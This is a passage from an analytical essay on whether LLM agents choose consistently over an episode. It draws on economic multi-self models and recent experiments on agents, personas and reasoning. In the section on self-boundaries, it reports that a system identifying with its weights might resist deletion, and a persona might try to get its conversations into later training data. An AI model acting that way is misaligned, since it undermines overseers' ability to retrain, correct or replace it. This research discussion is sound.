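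In the hosting log, the likely trigger was the note, so the log fits a different model better. Thomas Schelling, in a 1978 paper on what he called "egonomics", described people who are at odds with themselves over smoking or dieting. In his account two selves take turns, one that wants to keep to the diet and one that wants dessert, and circumstances such as a nearby dessert help to determine which is in command. The same self can come back many times, whereas Sunday's self is gone by Monday. If the software deleted the note from the agent's context, the ranking A, B, C might return in the same way. (What exactly would count as a self in a language model is a further question.)

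Human selves also differ from an agent's steps in having something to compete for. The self at time 1 enjoys the 100, and $u(c_t)$ in Laibson's formula represents that enjoyment. A step that recommends a hosting provider consumes nothing, and neither does the next step. An agent might still imitate human impatience, since it learned from text by impatient people, but it has no obvious reason of its own to favour the present step over the next.

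Training may even give the steps a common aim. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train agents, which means rewarding outputs that lead to good results. In the simplest version, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, one reward $R$ for the whole episode adjusts the probabilities at every step:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

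Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of output $y_t$ given context $h_t$, as before, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the average reward. The same $R$ multiplies the term for every step, so no step has a payoff of its own. Game theorists call players who share one payoff a *team*. When developers discount later rewards at all, they normally use a constant rate, which is Strotz's harmony case again.

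The equation describes what training rewards, and a finished model may fall short of it. The models Sinha and colleagues studied became less accurate after reading their own mistakes, which served no aim their training was likely to reward. The aim may also be too general to prevent a reversal. If training has taught the model to do what the user wants at every step, a note that the team values support can change its judgment of what the user wants, so that later steps pursue the same aim in a different way.

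A common aim also doesn't guarantee that a plan will last. He and Zhou mention that time inconsistency can also arise when someone balances the average result against its variance, a measure of risk. Suppose an agent managing a fund is told to maximize the average final amount minus a quarter of its variance. A fair coin first determines whether the fund holds 10 or 0. If it holds 10, nothing more happens. If it holds 0, the agent can stop or accept a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal chances.

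Before the coin lands, the agent should plan to accept the gamble. The fund would then end with 10 three times out of four, for an average of 7.5 and a variance of 18.75, which gives a score of about 2.8. If it planned to decline, the average would be 5 and the variance 25, for a score of −1.25. But once the coin has put the fund at 0, the gamble scores $5 - 25/4 = -1.25$ and stopping scores 0, so the agent declines, even though its plan already allowed for this result. Before the coin lands, the gamble reduces risk because it could raise the fund from 0 to the 10 it would have held had the coin landed the other way. Afterwards, the agent no longer counts that other outcome. It therefore abandons its plan even though it follows the same instruction at every step and discounts nothing.

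### The absent-minded driver

Steps can also share an aim but lack a common memory. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) posed a well-known puzzle about this situation, and *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) uses it as a simple example in a general theory of sequential decisions. A driver is going home at night on a road with two exits that look the same. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he passes both.

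The driver can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he can't tell them apart. The best he can do is to continue with some probability $p$ at any exit he comes to. His expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. If he always continued he would get only 1, so he does better by leaving his choice partly to chance.

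The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. He always comes to the first one but to the second only two times out of three, so he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that this is the first. If he now picks a new probability $p$ to use from here on, his expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p),$$

and this is highest at $p = 1/3$. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he knew all along that he would come to an exit.

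Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. If we treat the drivers at the two exits as separate selves, and the other one continues with probability 2/3, then continuing is worth $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = 2$ at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of $\frac{3}{5}\cdot 2 + \frac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = 1.6$. Leaving is also worth $\frac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = 1.6$ on average. Neither self can gain by departing from the plan, so the plan is an equilibrium among selves. Treating the driver as two decision-makers removes the apparent inconsistency, even though both want the same thing.

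The story fits a language model better than it fits any real driver. If compaction leaves an agent with the same context at two points in an episode, the model has to compute the same probabilities at both. Suppose such an agent faces the driver's payoffs and has learned the best $p$ in training. In two episodes out of nine, it will continue at the first exit and stop at the second. A tester would see it choose differently from the same menu, which violates WARP, even though the agent would be doing as well as it could. If the software added a counter to the context, as Waites did for compactions, the agent could continue at the first exit, stop at the second and get 4 every time.

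### An agent that stops waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes the language-model experiment that most resembles the economists' cases. The researchers adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the agent wrote either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the episode with a reward of 1, and waiting to the end brought 2. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with models from eight families, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek 3.1. They varied whether agents could see what others did, whether agents had to use a self-questioning tool before deciding, and the age and degree of craving assigned in the agents' instructions.

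The agent ate early in 14,025 trajectories, or 16.6% of the total. (The paper gives 17.6%, apparently because it averages over the 512 combinations of model and condition.) The assigned role mattered most. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the roles, almost every agent waited until the end. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference, and requiring agents to question themselves slightly raised the odds of eating.

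Bogdanov and colleagues count every decision to eat early as a failure of consistency over time. But the rules allowed the agents to eat "at any time", so eating early broke no instruction. An agent assigned the role of a child who craves marshmallows may even have been following its instructions by eating.

Eating early isn't time-inconsistent either, unless the agent had planned to wait. An agent that discounts at a constant rate, with $\delta = 0.95$ per step, values two marshmallows after 20 steps at $2 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 0.72$. That is less than the 1 it gets from eating one now, so it eats one immediately, as it would always have planned to do. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 1$ plans to wait, because shortly before the start it values one marshmallow at the first step at 0.4 and two at the end at 0.8. At the first step, it values them at 1 and 0.8, so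 it eats one. Only the second agent is time-inconsistent, but both records show an agent eating one marshmallow at the first step.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, explain why this difficulty is general. Time inconsistency is a mismatch between plan and action, but a record of the choices actually made, which they call *on-path data*, doesn't include abandoned plans. The marshmallow study has on-path data, but the agents were not asked for their plans. They did write out their thoughts, so searching the early ones for statements like "I will wait for two" might find some plans that they later dropped.

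Most agents that ate did so after waiting. Only 6.2% of trajectories, roughly a third of the early claims, ended in the opening minute. Impatience alone can't explain the later ones. With $k$ steps to go, waiting to the end is worth $2\beta\delta^k$, which never falls as $k$ shrinks, while eating is always worth 1. So if waiting was the better choice at the start, it remains the better choice at every later step. The same holds for any discounting in which a reward doesn't lose value as it comes closer.

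Chance could account for some of the late claims. An agent that waits with a probability of 99% at each step will still eat before the wait ends in 18% of its episodes. But a constant chance would not produce the early peak, or the second rise near the end that appeared in two of the models. The agents' explanations also changed. Among those that ate in the first few minutes, 42.6% gave a craving as the reason. By the last few minutes this had fallen to 16%, while tiredness or boredom accounted for 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely learned how people talk about self-control, and don't claim that anything in the model was depleted. On that view, a message that 17 minutes had passed led the agent to write as if it were tired.

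A tester could look for time inconsistency by asking the agent for its plan before the first step. The answer would become part of the context and might itself make the agent wait, so it would be better to ask in one copy of the episode and observe the choices in another. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest looking for "smoking guns", such as a sacrifice made to limit one's own later choices. If an agent gave up part of its reward to have the option of eating removed, that would be strong evidence that it was a sophisticated chooser that expected its later choices to conflict with its current preferences.

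### Asking an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested a weaker kind of commitment. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching documents, and ran each question ten times. At the third step of some runs, they prompted the agent to commit to a strategy, state it, follow it through and not "change strategies or start over". In other runs, they added a filler prompt of equal length, telling the agent to carry on at its own pace, and in a third group they added nothing.

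| Average over 100 questions | No added text | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Share of distinct action sequences | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The first row shows how much the number of steps varied across a question's ten runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This variation was 28% lower with the commitment prompt than with filler, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But more than half of the difference arose because the runs with filler varied more than those with no added text. Variation was 15% lower with the commitment prompt than with no added text, but that difference was not significant after correction, and the prompt didn't improve accuracy.

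The filler matched the commitment prompt only in length. The two also differed in tone and in whether they mentioned a strategy, so the experiment can't show which part of the prompt made the difference.

It also doesn't measure whether an agent keeps to a plan, because Mehta and Datta compared the lengths of ten runs of the same question. The runs can all have the same number of steps even if the agent changes its mind in every one, and they can differ widely even if it follows its plan to the end each time. To find out whether the prompt makes an agent follow its stated strategy, an experimenter would have to compare the strategy it stated at the next step with what it did afterwards.

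In Strotz's terms, the experimenters used the prompt to ask the agent for a promise. The promise leaves every option open, and the experimenters imposed it on the agent, whereas Strotz's consumer chooses to bind a later self. An agent could bind its later steps more firmly by sending its recommendation to the user right away or giving up access to a tool. Like the note in the hosting log, a promise in the context can influence later steps only through the text.

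A promise may do harm even when it works. The agent consistently answered four questions wrong without the prompt, and it still got all four wrong with it. Across the 100 questions, accuracy tended to fall slightly where variation fell the most. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt as a general remedy because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. The person who locked away the 100 at time 0 gave up nothing by the standards of their time-0 self, because no news could arrive before time 1. But an agent searching documents is likely to learn something at almost every step, so a promise not to change strategy may stop it from using what it finds.

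## Which part of the system could count as a self

Strotz's selves are easy to tell apart because each has its own date. An agent's episode has no such obvious divisions. If the choices in the hosting log came from different choosers, the note looks like the border between them, but only because the ranking changed there. A tester who draws a border wherever the ranking changes will always find that each self is consistent. The third reading therefore needs a border that the tester can fix before looking at the choices.

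In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. A consistency test needs only a unit whose choices we should expect to fit one ranking, and that unit need not be a mind. The table lists six candidates, roughly from smallest to largest.

| Candidate | What stays the same | What can vary | Where to expect consistency |
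|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The weights and the whole context | Nothing | Nowhere, since there is only one draw |
| Step | The weights and the context at the start | The reasoning written during the step | Among choices made in one output |
| Stretch between summaries | The weights and the text already in the context | New text | Among choices since the last summary |
| Episode | The task and normally the weights | The rest of the context | Among all choices in the episode |
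| Persona | Values and character traits | Tasks, facts and conversations | Wherever the persona is active |
| Trained model | The weights | Every context | Across all episodes and roles |

### Selves within a single step

A model computes each token separately, so we could count each computation as a self. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that if anything in a language model is conscious, the only plausible candidates are these single computations and the hardware that runs the model. That may be reasonable in a theory of consciousness, but a chooser that lasts for only one token often can't finish writing a provider's name, and it never makes a second choice that could conflict with its first.

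A step is a more natural unit because it ends in an action or a message. But an agent can change its mind several times within a step. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then moved one cell up, down, left or right. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate answer each time, and recorded the model's most probable move.

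Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times per decision before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. If every change marked a new self, an average decision would contain seven selves. The true number of changes may be higher, since the model could have switched and switched back between two tested points.

Okcu and colleagues also showed that one added sentence can change the model's preferred move. They inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct. When that choice was not the move the model eventually made, the sentence always changed the preferred move if the eventual move had a probability below 70% at that point. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the sentence changed the preferred move 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. The added sentence contained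 no new fact about the grid, so it resembles the unsupported note in the hosting log, although the experimenters wrote it.

If every piece of text that shifts a choice creates a new self, a single step can contain many selves. This is the *slicing problem*. A typical decision in this experiment took about 1,480 tokens of reasoning, any of which might slightly shift the probabilities. With that many selves, a consistency test cannot rule anything out.

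We can limit the number of selves by letting the same self return, as in Schelling's account of dieters. The grid offers only four moves, so if we identify a self by the move it prefers, a decision can involve at most four selves, however often they alternate. But identifying selves by what they choose again places the boundaries between them wherever they are needed to keep each self consistent.

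The switches may not have been changes of preference. The model may have wanted to reach the goal throughout and have been working out which move would get it there. The researchers classified each sentence in 1,004 decisions, and 68% of the sentences before the model settled on a move were about reading the grid, compared with 29% afterwards.

The switches look more like a calculation in progress than a succession of selves with different aims. One finding seems to count against this explanation. The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings before and after each of 682 switches, and an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. But the questions covered only the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. A model comparing two long routes could switch between them without changing any of those answers.

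We can avoid dividing a step into smaller parts by counting only the action at its end as a choice. A diner who wavers between two dishes and then orders one has made one choice, and it seems fair to treat an agent's reasoning the same way. The software records where each step starts and ends, so these boundaries don't depend on the choices.

But a step usually makes only one choice. If each step is a self, the hosting log records six choosers with one choice each, and none of them can have violated WARP. A tester could get several choices from one such self by asking the agent to compare all three pairs in one message. Otherwise, the log shows an inconsistency only if choices made at separate steps must be consistent with each other, and some philosophers deny that even a person's choices at different times must be.

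### What an episode carries forward

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because successive parts of one conversation may run on different servers, and one server may handle many conversations at once. For an agent working on a single task, the thread amounts to the episode.

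The thread has a clear boundary, which a tester can fix in advance. However, Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers also looks for coherent apparent beliefs and desires in whatever we are talking to. If a single chooser must be coherent, someone could take a failed consistency test as evidence that the thread wasn't one. A tester who treats the thread as the chooser has to rule out that interpretation before running the test.

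Birch rejects the thread because he thinks the transcript and the shared weights are the only connections between one computation and the next, and that they are too little. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, pointing to *attention*, the mechanism that lets later tokens draw on sets of numbers the model computed while processing earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at token 101 has 64,000 such links to the tokens before it.

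These links can carry something like an intention. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, and guided Claude towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A reader who saw only the transcript up to that point could not have known about the plan.

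If the software moves the conversation to another server running the same model, that server can recompute the plan from the transcript. If the software switches to a different model after "His hunger", the new model interprets the text in its own way and may plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in a conversation that switches models, while Chalmers counts one. Either rule can be applied because the software can record every switch.

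Their argument also suggests treating compaction as a boundary between selves, although they don't discuss it. Compaction replaces the agent's earlier text with a summary, so the same model may not be able to reconstruct what it was planning. Between compactions, the agent can normally see its earlier choices and most of the evidence behind them, so we can reasonably expect it to be consistent. After a compaction, it may reverse a choice only because the summary left out an email.

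But compaction happens when the context is full, regardless of what the agent prefers. The hosting log would normally be too short to trigger it. And when the software clears old tool results one at a time, no single moment separates one stretch from the next.

### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* to mean a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The main example is the helpful assistant that developers train their models to be. On one view they consider, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. A conversation could then contain several minds, each with its own values, as the third reading requires.

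They also describe a way to find the borders without looking at choices. Lu and colleagues had models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded their *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The largest difference between roles ran from typical assistants, such as a librarian, to characters like ghosts and demons. In one conversation, questions about the model's own experience gradually moved Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end, and it began to claim to be conscious. When the researchers kept its activations from drifting too far, the claims stopped.

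Preferences seem to change with the persona. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity that reflects how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this activity was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in a model with an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing.

An agent's earlier output can also help to sustain a persona. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted away from the assistant persona, then asked ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies towards the assistant persona by about 15%, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. They present this as a preliminary result from one model, but it shows that a model's earlier output can influence its later output through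 more than the visible text.

It is harder to say where one persona ends and the next begins. In the conversation about experience, the activations drifted gradually and fluctuated from token to token. Any border would be arbitrary unless models' activations tend to settle into distinct regions, and Beckmann and Butlin have only partial evidence that they do. A tester could choose a cut-off using other conversations and apply it to the log, but only with access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give outsiders. The assistant persona also seems to be inactive while the model processes a user's message, so a self defined by its persona would have gaps.

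A clear change of persona does not necessarily create a new self. A person whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same person, and an agent's new persona can still draw on everything that happened under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this is a real problem for the persona view. They respond to the brain injury comparison by pointing out that people have a continuous body, which a language model lacks.

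Other accounts give characters less definite boundaries. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest seeing a dialogue agent as playing one character or, with more nuance, as a superposition of many possible characters. If it is a superposition, the context may not settle which character is speaking, so there may be no moment when one character replaces another. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters are real enough to be treated as having beliefs and desires that continue through a conversation. On that view, a character naturally lasts as long as the conversation, much like Chalmers's thread.

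Of the six candidates, only the persona could be expected to give a single boundary between selves in the hosting log, at the note. If each step were a self, there would be a boundary between every two choices, and if the self were the episode or the trained model, there would be none. But a helpful assistant might write that the team seems to value support quality, so the same persona could have written the note. Unless the activations shifted at the note, the persona view would also imply a single self, and the reversals would still need an explanation.

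The persona view also gives reason to doubt that the note worked like an assigned role. Andrews tests consistency only within a role, but Beckmann and Butlin think many roles are shallow. They cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. Likewise, an adviser who starts to speak for a team that cares about support may be the same assistant in a different role.

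### The trained model, and whether we have to choose

The trained model has the clearest boundary, because anyone with the weights can check whether they have changed. Treating the model as the self also sets the strictest test, since the agent would have to rank options the same way in every episode, whatever its role or instructions. Chalmers objects that models behave too differently across contexts to qualify, and that a model, unlike a participant in a conversation, doesn't change as the conversation goes on.

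If we instead expect the model to apply the same rule in every context, even if the rule produces different rankings, we return to the first reading, in which there is a single chooser whose preferences change.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one right unit to count as the self. He asks what "I" refers to when a language model uses it. If a model says that talking to the user will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement would come from later training. If it says "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively", "I" refers to something within the conversation. We can move between these uses without confusion.

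His paper is about chatbots without reasoning or tools, but the point probably extends to agents. It is less helpful to a tester, who can choose what counts as one chooser to suit the question but can't change that choice halfway through. If a tester counts the episode as one chooser while the choices agree and as several once they conflict, no result could show that a chooser is inconsistent.

*The Artificial Self*, a paper and website about how AI systems understand themselves, describes six boundaries that a system could coherently adopt for its self: the weights, a persona, a conversation, the model with its tools and memory, a series of related models, or all the running copies of one model. All six are larger than a single step. The choice of boundary affects behaviour. A system that identifies with its weights might resist their deletion, while one that identifies with a persona might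 try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. In the paper's experiments, telling a system to adopt a different boundary could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

A tester could therefore write a boundary into the agent's instructions before the episode begins. That would fix how the agent is supposed to think of itself, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent chose by one ranking within that boundary. The instruction would also affect the agent's choices, and the agent's own output could later weaken that effect.

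### Constraints that are never active together

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) breaks an agent's identity down into the conditions that must be in place for it to act as the agent it describes, such as a role or a safety rule. The paper calls a condition active at a step if the system's state can make it affect the next output. A rule in a file is inactive until the software loads it into the context.

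Take a window of several steps. Let $s_j$ be the system's state at step $j$ and $g_i$ the $i$-th condition. Perrier and Bennett distinguish two requirements:

$$\text{Occurrence: } \forall i\ \exists j\ (s_j \models g_i), \qquad \text{Co-instantiation: } \exists j\ \forall i\ (s_j \models g_i).$$

*Occurrence* means that each condition is active at some step in the window. *Co-instantiation* means that all the conditions are active together at one or more steps.

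Suppose an agent may recommend only providers that are within budget and store their data in Europe, and it loads these two rules from separate files. When asked about the budget, it loads the first rule and states it correctly. When asked about data, it loads the second rule, which replaces the first, and states that correctly too. When it has to recommend a provider, it reloads only the budget rule and picks a cheap provider in Texas. Both rules were active during the episode, but never at the same step, so the agent's answers would suggest that it was following both rules and then broke one.

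Perrier and Bennett propose scoring each requirement by the share of windows that satisfy it. If one rule is active on even steps and the other on odd steps, occurrence scores 1 and co-instantiation scores 0. They also prove that giving an agent a search tool can lower its co-instantiation score, because long search results may push part of its identity out of the context. These results are theoretical, and Perrier and Bennett haven't yet measured the scores on real agents.

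Even co-instantiation doesn't guarantee that the agent had all its rules when it acted, since they may have been present together only at another step in the window. A tester has to examine the step at which the agent acted. If the window is one step long, co-instantiation and having all the rules at the time of action are the same requirement.

An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model could correctly report that a wall blocked its way but tried to move into the wall anyway. The report came from a separate query, so the model may not have used that information when it chose the move.

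If all of a self's commitments must be active together, an episode can be one self only as long as all of them are active at every step. A tester can check this from the contexts without looking at the choices. In the hosting log, the agent's instructions stayed in the context throughout, and the note added text without removing any. This criterion therefore gives no reason to place a boundary between selves at the note.

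### Scores for staying the same

In an earlier paper, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, try to measure how far an agent stays the same over time. They define its identity as the set of attributes that change by no more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$ over a chosen set of times $\mathcal{T}$:

$$a \in \mathcal{I} \iff \max_{s,\,t\,\in\,\mathcal{T}} d(a_s, a_t) \le \epsilon,$$

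where $\mathcal{I}$ is the identity, $a_t$ is the description of attribute $a$ at time $t$, and $d$ measures the difference between two descriptions. A tester can set $\epsilon$ and $\mathcal{T}$ beforehand, but the definition doesn't mark where one self ends. Any attribute that changes too much simply drops out of the identity. If "ranks A above B" was one of the hosting agent's attributes, it dropped out at the note, and the agent's identity is whatever remains.

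They propose five scores. *Identifiability* is the share of fresh starts from the same prompt in which the agent gives the expected name or role. *Continuity* is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that it answers correctly, and *consistency* is the share of answer pairs that agree when a question is reworded. *Persistence* compares the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals in successive sessions, and *recovery* measures how far corrections bring it back after a disturbance.

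Perrier and Bennett tried these scores on GPT-4o mini in five experiments. Identifiability was 0 in all five, though they note that a less strict rule for matching descriptions could change this. Some attributes also drifted more than others. In one experiment, the agent's role and version had changed considerably by the sixth turn, while its catchphrase stayed much the same.

The persistence score is hard to interpret. If $\bar{c}$ is the average change in the agent's description of itself from one session to the next, and $m$ is the largest difference between any two sessions, the score is roughly

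$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{\bar{c}}{m}.$$

Over eleven sessions, an agent that drifts steadily in one direction scores 0.9, no matter how far it ends up from where it started. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores about 0, because every change is as large as the largest one.

A high score is also a poor predictor of what an agent will do. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini had perfect persistence both with and without a tool for retrieving memories, but it planned much better without the tool. The consistency score comes closest to testing choices, but the tester may clear the context between questions, which would remove a note like the one in the hosting log. After writing that note, the hosting agent could still give the same name, role and goal as before, even though it now ranked A last.

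## How many selves a consistency test can allow

Even a tester who knows where one self would end and the next begin must decide how many selves to allow. If the test limits neither their number nor how they interact, every log passes. Economists have proved versions of this for selves that take turns, selves that decide together and selves that try to outguess one another.

### Enough orderings fit any choices

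Kalai and colleagues let several orderings share the work of explaining a choice function. The orderings $\succ_1, \dots, \succ_K$ explain $c$ if, for every menu $S$,

$$c(S) = \text{the option in } S \text{ that } \succ_k \text{ ranks highest, for at least one } k.$$

Because any of the orderings may apply to any menu, $N$ orderings are always enough to explain an agent's choices among $N$ options. The tester writes one ordering for each option, with that option at the top, and uses it whenever the agent picks that option. The tester could prepare this explanation before the agent had chosen anything.

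The agent's choices can always be explained with $N-1$ orderings. Let $b$ be an option the agent doesn't pick from the full menu. For every other option $a$, write one ordering with $a$ first and $b$ second. That ordering explains the choice whenever the agent picks $a$. When the agent picks $b$, the menu must be missing some other option $x$, so the choice is explained by the ordering that starts with $x$, where $b$ is the highest-ranked option left.

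Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options $N$ grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than $N-1$ orderings shrinks to zero. Because arbitrary choices therefore almost always need the maximum, they propose looking at the smallest number that works. If two orderings explained an agent's choices from every possible menu drawn from twenty providers, that would be a remarkable regularity, but needing nineteen would be no evidence of one. With only three providers, as in the hosting log, two is already the maximum.

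One ordering can explain the choices of an agent with two motives. Kalai and colleagues show this with a person who weighs morality against self-interest, and the same is true of an agent that recommends hosting providers. Suppose it recommends the provider with the best support if that support meets a certain standard, and otherwise recommends the cheapest. One ordering explains all its choices, with the providers that meet the standard ranked first, from best support to worst, and the rest ranked below them, from cheapest to most expensive. But suppose the agent recommends the provider with the best support unless that provider is over budget, in which case it recommends the cheapest. If A is the cheapest and has poor support, B is affordable and has good support, and C has superb support but is over budget, the agent picks B from {A, B} and A from {A, B, C}. These choices violate WARP,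 and it takes two orderings to explain them.

The smallest number of orderings that explains a set of choices can also be misleading. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining a consistent habit of picking the second-best of $N$ options takes $\log_2 N$ orderings, rounded up. For a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine from a list of sixteen, that makes four. This doesn't suggest that the diner has four selves, since the diner probably just suspects that the cheapest wine is bad.

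Kalai and colleagues admit that counting orderings is crude. In the restaurant example, two orderings make a good explanation partly because a simple rule determines which one applies, based on whether frog's legs are on the menu. They call for research on such "structured" explanations. The third reading of the hosting log is structured in this way, with one ordering before the note and another after it.

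### Selves that decide together

In other models, every self contributes to every choice. One self might score the providers on price and another on support, and the agent picks the provider with the best combined score. If the agent adds the two scores, the sum is a single score, so the agent satisfies WARP. The models that economists, psychologists and marketing researchers use to explain odd choices let the menu affect how much each self counts.

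| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for price | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Score for support | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose each self's weight is the gap between the highest and lowest scores it gives to the options on the menu. On the menu {A, B}, the price self has a weight of 3 and the support self has a weight of 2. A scores $3 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 4 = 26$ and B scores $3 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6 = 21$, so the agent picks A. Adding C, which scores 3 on price and 0 on support, raises the support self's weight to 6. A now scores 42, B scores 45 and C scores 9, so the agent switches to B even though neither self has changed its scores for A or B.

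Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that researchers typically cannot test a multi-self model unless they limit the number of selves, even if they know exactly how the selves' preferences combine. They measure irrationality by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. The number of violations a model is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with its number of selves. In the working-paper version, Ambrus and Rozen add an assumption about the scale of the selves' utilities and find that, outside special cases, at most five selves are needed per violation. Such a model with ten selves can therefore explain almost any two violations.

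### Selves that anticipate one another

Selves may also move in sequence, each predicting what the later ones will do, as in the equilibrium among selves that economists use for sophisticated people. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, study games of this kind, in which players move one at a time along a branching tree whose endpoints are the options. If an option isn't on the menu, the branches that lead only to it disappear. Working backward from the endpoints then gives one outcome per menu. Bossert and Sprumont prove that for every choice function, some tree and set of players produce it.

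One of their examples has five players. Player 1 hands the decision to player 2 or player 3. Player 2 chooses between A and B and prefers B. Player 3 hands the decision to player 4, who chooses between A and B and prefers A, or to player 5, who chooses between A and C and prefers C. Player 1 ranks the options A, C, B, and player 3 ranks them B, C, A. If one of a player's two options is missing, the player takes the other.

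| Menu | Player 2 would pick | Player 4 would pick | Player 5 would pick | Result if player 3 decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A | A | A | A |
| A, C | A | A | C | C | A |
| B, C | B | B | C | B | B |
| A, B, C | B | A | C | C | C |

With all three options available, player 1 expects player 2's move to lead to B and player 3's to lead to C, and prefers C. The group therefore chooses C, although it chooses A or B over C when either is paired with C alone. Every player has a stable ranking and predicts the others correctly. Jiangtao Li's later paper, *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (2017), extends the result to probabilistic choices, such as a language model's.

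The theorem depends on the freedom to invent the tree. In this example, A appears at three endpoints and B at two. Bossert and Sprumont mention two earlier papers that restricted this freedom. Indrajit Ray and Lin Zhou (2001) fixed the tree and who moves at each point, and Yongsheng Xu and Zhou (2007) allowed each option only one endpoint. Under either restriction, some choices no longer fit. A tester of language-model agents can do the same, because the software records which step acted when and which tools it could use. If the log shows six steps in a row, the tester has no good reason to explain it with a five-player game of another shape.

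### How often coin flips would pass

The hosting log has six choices between two options, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible logs. An agent that flipped a coin each time would produce each log equally often, so the share of logs that pass a test is that agent's chance of passing. The smaller the share, the more demanding the test. The economist Stephen Bronars proposed this approach for revealed-preference tests in 1987. The table also covers the case where the agent goes through the three pairs twice before the note and twice after it, which gives 4,096 possible logs.

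| What the tester allows | Passing logs, six choices | Passing logs, twelve choices |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 6 (9.4%) | 6 (0.15%) |
| Two selves, with the border at the midpoint | 36 (56%) | 36 (0.9%) |
| Two selves, with the border anywhere | 48 (75%) | 156 (3.8%) |
| Two selves that can alternate freely | 64 (100%) | 4,096 (100%) |
| A new self for every choice | 64 (100%) | 4,096 (100%) |

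There are six ways to rank three providers, and each produces exactly one log. With a border at the midpoint, each of the two selves can have any of the six rankings, which allows $6 \times 6 = 36$ logs. Letting the tester move the border adds 12 logs in which the choices in one half form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Moving the border by one choice splits that cycle between the two selves.

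In the actual log, the border can only fall between choices 3 and 4, where the agent wrote its note. The agent picks A over B at choice 1 and B over A at choice 4, so the border must fall between those two choices. It picks A over C at choice 3 and C over A at choice 6, so the border must also fall between those two.

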